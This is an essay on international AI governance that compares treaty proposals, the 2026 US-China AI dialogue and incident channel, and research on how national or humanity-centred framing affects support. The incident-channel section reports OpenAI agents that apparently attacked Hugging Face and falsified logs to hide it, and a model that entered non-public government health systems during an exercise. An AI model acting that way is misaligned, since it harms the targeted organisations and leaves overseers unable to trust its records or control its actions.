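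Suppose an Indian university wants to train a model for Indian languages with 5 × 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100s about five weeks. Under the MIRI treaty, it would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. India has a disputed border with China, and its government would be letting Chinese officials decide what its universities may build. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let China keep nuclear weapons. The MIRI treaty is fairer in that respect, since its founders accept the same ban on superintelligence as everyone else, but they would also decide whether much smaller projects could go ahead.

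Members must also assist "reasonable measures" to stop such work in non-member states, or at least not impede them. Under *Article XII*, in the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, these measures should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If they failed, a member could take stronger "necessary and proportionate" action against a member or non-member. Brazil could therefore have to tolerate action against a neighbour without having voted on it. Since non-members would face sanctions and lose access to chips, signatures would be weak evidence that states found the terms fair.

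Plan A offers third states more. Published research would be especially valuable, because India could keep using it if the deal collapsed. Access to AI systems would be less secure, since the owners would keep the weights, and a collapse could also destroy the data centres that ran them. The promised wealth is vaguer still, because Astral Codex Ten mentions a share for other countries but gives no amount. In the scenario, the American dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for sharply falling prices.

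The amount would matter because small differences in growth would compound quickly. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years (1.25¹⁰). The two governments would limit growth to prevent this. But if their economies doubled every year while Brazil's grew by 50 per cent, Brazil's economy would shrink relative to theirs by a factor of about 18 over the same period. Brazil would be far richer than today but might have much less influence.

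The host countries would take a particular risk. The proposal uses Canada and Mongolia because they are the places "least secure against their rival's military intervention". If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to take over the Chinese data centres, and China would do the same in Mongolia. Kokotajlo expects this to destroy the computers without bloodshed and avoid a world war. Foreign troops could still enter Mongolia because of a dispute between two other countries.

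Plan A does leave third states more freedom in one way. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there would be no single global regulator and that each country would supervise its own companies while others watched. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined a lenient Indian regulator approving a new training method, and American officials, busy with other complaints, taking weeks to notice that it makes models more capable. By then, in this scenario, European and American companies have copied the method, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis over models that seem only a little smoother to use. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half. The same problem could start with a lenient regulator in Washington, so giving India less freedom would not solve it.

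Concentrating control in two governments has its own dangers. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog found the prospect of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all the world's computing power at least as frightening as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. But their Council begins with two governments, so multilateral control would depend on both agreeing to share power.

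Third states would also depend on the founders' judgement of the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone must decide whether an unexplained use of computing power is an accounting error or part of a secret project. If Washington and Beijing both preferred to overlook a violation, perhaps to save the deal, Brazil would need its own access to the data to object. Research transparency would give it some of that access. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would receive information about declared training runs, but the treaty doesn't promise it to everyone.

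### An agreement that starts with middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises the ASI (artificial superintelligence) Prevention proposal, under which middle powers would act without waiting for the superpowers. The paper argues that these countries can neither compete seriously in the race nor stop it alone, so they may have to resort to a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps AI under control and still respects their sovereignty after it wins. According to the paper, they would do better to join forces and prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

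The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population, so a government could sign without having to confront a superpower alone. The European Union and India together would probably meet both conditions. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia would easily have enough economic output, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. Unless China joined, a coalition without India would need many other populous countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. Being needed would give these countries bargaining power over the terms, which neither two-power plan offers them.

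Members would accept limits and inspections like those in the MIRI treaty. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all members would respond together, first with stricter export controls and then with sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, treating the research as equivalent to an armed attack.

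The hope is that growing membership would eventually change the superpowers' calculations. If either the United States or China joined, the other would face a much larger group and might join to avoid being the last one outside.

The coalition's power would depend heavily on who joined. The Netherlands could slow both superpowers by withholding its chip-making machines. Brazil and India could close their large markets to American AI services, but this would also hurt their own companies. An Indian software firm that had built its products on an American model would have to replace that model, perhaps with a worse one. Under either two-power plan, the firm could keep using current models.

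Governments might also find it hard to stay together. According to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, believes that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has an interest in saying so, because his government gains if allies deal with it separately, but the difficulty is real. Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so Washington could threaten them with far more than the loss of trade in AI. The proposal would spread retaliation across all members, but no other member could replace that protection.

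The superpowers also have far more money to spend on AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in private American AI investment in 2025, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match it. This coalition would not need to match it, since blocking a project can cost less than building a rival one. But investment on that scale suggests American companies expect very large gains, and they might accept losing some foreign markets to get them.

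According to the proposal, its main weakness is timing. If members acted early, trade pressure might be enough to stop a superpower from pursuing superintelligence. Once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation could fail to stop it. Members would then have to choose between giving up and using force against a country with nuclear weapons. Most members have no nuclear weapons, so their threat of force would be hard to believe.

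## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China started regular talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. These steps are far less than a binding slowdown would require. After the two presidents met in November, an American official also announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. Both governments kept pursuing national advantage, so these agreements give some idea of how much two rivals can agree on while they compete.

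### The talks from May to September

The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan a few days later.

American officials defended the talks in national terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads them for the United States, said he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead. He also promised to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI safeguards and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July, former officials quoted in Chow's (2026) *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* argued that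 talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn similar things about the United States.

On 20 September Bessent discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which listed three results on AI:

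- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits"
- a communication channel between the two governments for incidents
- a further exchange by November 2026

Both governments announced the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Either government could therefore abandon the arrangements without breaking a treaty.

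### Two names for one dialogue

The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

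A Chinese spokesperson, quoted by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), said that China respected the American wording and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. The reply was polite but did not adopt that wording. According to Xinhua, Guo again spoke of a dialogue on AI on 28 September and stressed the central role of the UN, which the White House fact sheet on the talks had not mentioned in its passages on AI.

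The name used for the technology could affect what the channel covers. If "SI" meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense, the channel would exclude an accident with a less capable system, such as an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers, but the US government's broader sense would include it. A written list of reportable incidents would remove the ambiguity, whatever the two sides call the technology.

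The presidents also described the discussions differently. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. These accounts of China's position are hard to reconcile, and Xi's published remarks support neither. He called for AI to develop under human control and did not propose a halt.

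### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, and that neither country should have illusions about their differences. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives a fuller summary.

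Exchanging test methods would not commit either government to act on the results. An American laboratory could share its test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a Chinese company could run the test, find a problem and release its model anyway. The exchange could still be valuable, because an effective test is a best-shot good that many developers can use once one team has shared it.

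China's public statements were less specific. At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie Feng called for cooperation and careful management of differences. He mentioned technology as one field for cooperation, but the account of his speech in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) includes neither model testing nor human judgement. Two days later, an editorial in the state-run China Daily welcomed the dialogue but called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

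On 16 November a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, Yicai reported.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. China's account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The United States had not published an account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese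 state news agency, quoted by Rediff (2026).

Bessent made a more specific claim on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

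The first of these two statements covers every military decision an AI system makes, including a single drone's choice of target. The second might allow that drone to act alone, as long as no system could start a large operation by itself. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

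No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published on 24 November. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was better documented, since both governments included it in their published accounts.

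| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and benefits | Published in September | Published in September |
| Incident channel | Published in September | Published in September |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording but uses "AI" |
| Testing models before release | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the September summary |
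| Human control of AI in general | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Xi called for it in September and November |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in the written statements |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often say things their officials leave out of a summary. But other governments cannot hold China to a promise that only an American official has reported.

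The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November under the same two officials, Bessent and He, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of it.

### What an incident channel needs

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963 so they could send messages faster. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger, according to a Lawfare article proposing an AI hotline. Speed would also matter for AI, but a government first has to know that an incident has happened and that a system from its own country caused it.

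A company usually has that knowledge first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why this is difficult. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had falsified logs to hide their activity. If the target had been a Chinese power company, American officials could not have explained the attack to Beijing for at least a week after it ended, even with a perfect hotline.

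The governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. If the threshold is too low, officials may overlook an important alert among too many others, but if it is too high, the warning may come after the other side has started to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

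The channel also needs people who can understand the alerts, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. A diplomat could report that an agent had escaped from a test, but an engineer on the other side would want to know how it spread and how to block it. Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what either government must do after an alert.

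Answering the engineer's questions could expose secrets. A description of how an agent broke into a network reveals what the model can do and which weakness it exploited, and the receiving government could use that weakness itself. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could limit a first alert to the time of the incident, the affected systems and the steps for containing the damage, and leave out how the model works.

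A simple calculation shows which incidents a government would report voluntarily. Suppose an AI system from Arland accidentally causes damage in Borland. Reporting the accident would cause Arland a loss of *c* in embarrassment and revealed secrets. If Arland stays silent, there is a probability *q* that Borland mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, causing Arland a loss of *L*. If a report would prevent retaliation, Arland gains from reporting when *qL* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 5 and *L* is 100, Arland gains from reporting even when *q* is only 6 per cent.

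But if the system escapes its controls inside an Arland laboratory and harms nobody abroad, *q* is close to zero and Arland has little reason to report it. That might be the most useful incident for Borland to hear about, because its own laboratories may rely on the same safeguards. A voluntary channel is therefore better suited to preventing accidental war than to spreading early warnings about loss of control.

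logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, nevertheless recommends a voluntary channel that imposes no enforceable commitments, since the two governments are more likely to accept one. The newsletter also recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that officials know how to use the channel before they need it.

Regular meetings have not always protected other channels from politics. The two militaries' talks on safety at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They continued in November 2026 despite the chip dispute, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).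 The AI dialogue may be more exposed to that dispute because its officials also negotiate on trade, and the trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027.

### The proposal for common risk terms

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks without sharing technology. Common terms would help define the threshold for alerts. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so officials discussing an "AI safety incident" might have different events in mind. They could instead define an incident by its visible effects, as when an AI agent enters a computer system in the other country without anyone having instructed it to. Neither government would have to reveal anything about the model to use that definition.

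American researchers have made a similar suggestion. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* puts shared definitions first among four tasks for the two governments, ahead of routine information sharing, notification procedures and reviews after incidents. Agreeing on definitions would be a modest step, but the other three tasks depend on it.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent in 2015 when they published a glossary of nuclear terms, drawn up under Chinese leadership. It gave their diplomats a common reference, but China's arsenal still grew substantially over the following decade. Common terms for AI might likewise prevent misunderstandings while leaving both countries free to build whatever they want.

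### What each government gave up

Neither country depends on the other for protection, and each could have refused these talks without much harm, so their agreement is good evidence that both saw some benefit in it. It is much weaker evidence of restraint, because nothing that both governments published requires either one to delay a model, admit an inspector or report a particular incident.

The military understanding could restrain both countries if they put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in a few minutes is involved in each decision but has little control over it. Outsiders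 would find it very hard to verify compliance, because the same weapon could operate with or without a human's approval depending on its software.

Competitive language continued alongside the talks. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. In the week of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions.

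China had its own national reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. The two governments could agree on warnings and talks because these did not affect who was ahead. Neither government has offered limits on training, which would affect their relative positions.

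### The position of other states

No third country has a part in the dialogue or a right to receive alerts. logogram defends a bilateral channel on the grounds that the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and that fewer parties are easier to coordinate and have fewer competing agendas. This is reasonable for an emergency in which two nuclear powers might misread each other's actions. Everyone else would also gain if a warning prevented a war between the two.

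Bilateral alerts are less useful when the damage occurs in a third country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The new channel would not have required anyone to warn Australia, because Australia is not part of it.

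Other states are pursuing their own agreements. In late November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). The two countries also promised to continue talks on export controls, which matter to China because they cover Dutch chip-making machines.

The bilateral dialogue could do more for other countries if it moved on to the duties of developers. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If Washington and Beijing each required serious safety tests at home, a hospital in Kenya that used an American or Chinese model would be safer, even though Kenya's government did not help set the rules.

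## Whether the wording of a plan changes what states and publics accept

The United States and China each described their 2026 talks on AI to suit their own public, and the difference in wording did not prevent a modest agreement. It is harder to tell whether wording could determine if a more demanding agreement succeeds, because governments that describe a plan differently often change its terms as well.

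### Approval at home

A government that signs a treaty has to satisfy its own country as well as the other side. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. Governments bargain with each other at one level, while at the other each bargains with the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose support it needs to carry out the deal. Putnam called the range of agreements that would get this support a government's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal that both countries will approve only if their win-sets overlap.

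Suppose Arland and Borland are negotiating over how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centres. Arland's parliament would accept up to six visits, and Borland's would reject any treaty with fewer than four, so they could settle on four, five or six. If Arland's prime minister argues that inspections would reveal what Borland is hiding, her parliament might accept up to ten, which would leave more room for a deal. If she argues that Borland's inspectors are spies, it might accept only two, and no deal would be possible. Both arguments appeal only to Arland's security, but they have opposite effects.

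Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can strengthen a negotiator. If Arland's delegates can truthfully say that their parliament would never accept more than four visits, Borland may settle for four. A government may therefore tolerate hostile opinion at home because it helps in the talks, although this increases the risk of no deal.

In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, after opponents argued that other states could cheat without being caught. A binding AI treaty would face the same objection, and a president could hardly answer it without talking about American security. Fear of China also helps pass other measures. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could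 "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

Polls of American voters only partly support this view. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37 per cent rated it 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found less enthusiasm in June 2026, when 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called this leadership important.

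Many voters who value leading China in AI would still risk that lead for safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which a majority, when they had to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A poll in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, had a similar result, but the group that commissioned it represents actors, musicians and writers, whose work AI threatens. If these results are right, a president who wanted to limit AI might not need to promise voters victory over China, though senators could still demand that promise.

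### How rivals hear national wording

Foreign governments also hear what leaders tell their own voters. In the game where two states choose whether to race or hold, a state that sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster should hold only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold too. Suppose Borland puts that likelihood at 55 per cent. If Arland's president then promises "dominance" and Borland lowers its estimate to 45 per cent, Borland's best choice changes from holding to racing, even though Arland has not bought any chips.

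A cautious rival might ignore the speech, however, because a government that secretly planned to race could still praise cooperation. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, China's cooperative language probably combines real conviction with diplomatic strategy. American officials cannot tell from the language alone how much of each it contains, but they can learn more from China's budgets, laws and willingness to admit inspectors. Hostile language is also ambiguous, since a leader may use it only to win votes.

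Wording may also affect which policies officials consider at all. Boine, a legal scholar, argues that the stories policymakers tell about AI determine what regulation covers, so choosing a narrative is a form of governance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing on the AI race by arguing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". This framing made safety testing seem to help China.

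The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge also criticises the focus on two superpowers. Its researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They concluded that most of the world was developing a different approach to AI governance, which Western governments were overlooking. A government that overlooks this approach may miss possible partners.

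The language of a race can lead to different policies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that this language encourages American companies to move faster, but also encourages the government to treat AI as a security matter, shut foreigners out and even license American development. Supporters and opponents of a safety rule can both appeal to the national interest, so the framing alone does not determine which side wins.

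### Sears's study of threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, argued that national framing has repeatedly kept great powers from dealing with dangers to everyone. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), and its abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

Sears built on the idea of "macrosecuritization", which means securitising a threat on behalf of a group larger than one state, in this case humanity. No world authority can act for humanity, so he thought the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed. Two narratives compete to persuade them. In "humanity securitization", everyone is in danger and the technology is the threat. In "national securitization", the nation is in danger and its rival is the threat. Sears argued that when the national narrative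 prevails, great powers put their own strength ahead of human survival, and he named three conditions that decide which narrative prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much influence the domestic groups that promote each narrative have, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threats

He considered about ten attempts to rally states against a common danger, including ozone depletion and climate change. He studied three in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, which ended with the Baruch Plan; the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972; and AI since 2014. In each case he asked which narrative had prevailed among the great powers and whether they had then taken extraordinary action.

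The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a narrative. It banned a whole class of weapons, but President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly for reasons of national security. The United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones, which poorer states might have used as a cheap way to threaten it. Concern for national security therefore helped produce a ban that served everyone. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

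The conditions Sears identified could also explain both the rhetoric and the outcome. A government that fears losing its position may denounce its rival and refuse a treaty because of that fear, in which case different rhetoric would not change the outcome. To test whether the narrative had an effect of its own, a researcher would need cases in which it changed while the balance of power and the terms on offer stayed the same, and three cases are unlikely to provide them. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also studied the atomic talks of the 1940s but gave a different explanation. They argue that in a world of sovereign states, policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats, making them seem permanent rather than urgent.

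Universal wording also has risks. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that a security policy centred on humankind, which Sears had proposed in an earlier article, could end up serving "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", because someone has to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures to take, and those who already have the most power are likely to do so. The draft treaty that would let the United States and China veto other countries' training runs raises this concern, although the treaty's stated justification is the danger of human extinction.

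In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) sees less conflict between national security and human survival. He thinks the language of national security has obscured the danger nuclear weapons pose to everyone, but he also notes that a state that ignores this danger fails at its own central aim of survival. A government could use that argument to defend a shared limit to voters who care only about their own country.

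### Whether treating AI as a security matter is self-fulfilling

Critics have applied Sears's argument to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which called superintelligence a matter of national security. By one count, the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. The critics say the essay could help cause the race it predicts, because officials who believe national survival depends on winning will race even against a rival that isn't racing. Such officials, they argue, will also struggle to carry out the later slowdown that Aschenbrenner hoped for, because they will have told the public that supremacy is vital.

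These counts show what the essay emphasises, but not that any official changed a policy after reading it. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes how such an essay could influence policy without anyone intending it. Leicht wrote shortly after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in 2025, and objected that both works treated a large role for the security services as inevitable.

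According to Leicht, several groups gain from predicting that role. Leading AI companies could become government suppliers that newcomers cannot displace. Defence contractors want long contracts. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer. Other organisations hear these predictions and rewrite their own proposals in security terms to avoid being left out. Money and attention follow, which helps make the prediction come true.

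Leicht thought the evidence at the time pointed the other way. American military spending on AI was small, and when President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb. Leicht feared that securitisation would hide decisions from experts and voters and would be very hard to reverse.

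One objection is that armed forces would want powerful AI whatever anyone wrote about it. Leicht concedes that the security interest could easily outweigh the obstacles, especially after a shock, and that some level of capability would make government intervention almost necessary. Later events fit this objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes AI-enabled systems as a fixture of modern warfare, used for surveillance, attack and target selection. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was also at least partly a reaction to what a model could do.

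The same events also fit Leicht's argument, because a self-fulfilling prophecy looks like an accurate forecast afterwards. The two explanations differ most over how far securitisation goes. Militaries will buy better drones without an essay to persuade them, but it takes more persuasion to treat every advance in AI as a threat, including a rival's translation software or medical models. Nuclear negotiators distinguished between kinds of weapon and between military and civilian uses. Officials who drew similar distinctions for AI could guard the most dangerous capabilities without making the whole technology a military contest.

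### Experiments on the frame

Researchers can test the effect of a plan's wording separately from its terms by giving similar groups of people different texts and then asking them about the same policies. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this with 2,000 Americans in 2018, years before chatbots and chip controls made AI a major political issue. In their experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the four groups then read a short news article.

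People in every group said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives the correlation between the two answers, which would be close to −1 if people saw the policies as opposites:

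| Argument in the article | Person quoted | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| No article | None | −0.06 |
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | −0.03 |
| The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | −0.12 |
| The arms race could raise that risk, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | −0.01 |

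According to GovAI, the warning about war that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but the other articles had little effect. Neither the appeal to national advantage nor the appeal to common humanity had a clear effect, and no article clearly changed support for cooperation. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, so many evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it. The near-zero correlations also suggest this.

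The experiment cannot show how people would respond without any mention of a race, because every group, including the one given no article, had read about a race. The articles also quoted different people, so the effect of the warning may have been partly due to Musk. The Hawking article contained much the same warning but had no clear effect. The appeal to humanity could have weakened the warning, Americans could have trusted Hawking less than Musk on this subject, or the difference could have arisen by chance.

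In a more recent preregistered experiment, one whose design the researcher had fixed publicly beforehand, Cheng (2026) found that messages about a foreign technological threat made people feel significantly less positive about a foreign AI system. He also traced how stories of national victimhood spread from a dispute over sanctions to people's judgement of the foreign system itself. If that happens widely, chip controls may make the public in the targeted country more suspicious of American AI in general, including American safety tools. However, people who dislike a foreign chatbot do not necessarily oppose a treaty.

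Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a useful comparison because it varied the terms of plans rather than their wording. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between two invented proposals at a time. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied the combinations and calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature.

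Putting safety first made the largest difference. People chose safety-first proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They favoured international over national governance by only about 3 points, roughly 51.5 to 48.5 per cent. This gap was wider for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international governance. In the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This suggests that a country's position in the AI race affects public opinion, although seven countries are too few to establish it. Presenting a plan as global cooperation might therefore win support in Brazil or Germany but add little in the United States and China, where the most powerful laboratories are.

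Who proposes a plan may also matter. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports on a Pew poll in 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, followed by the EU, with the United States and China behind. A German or Kenyan minister might therefore win more support for the same rules by presenting them as national policy than as an American or Chinese plan. This is an argument for national framing of a shared framework, as long as each country supplies its own framing.

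Alarming people about AI in general might not make them want less of it in their armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, though the researchers had expected them to be less so. One possible reason is that people who fear AI also fear facing an enemy that has it. The survey did not vary any wording, so it cannot test that explanation.

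### National narratives

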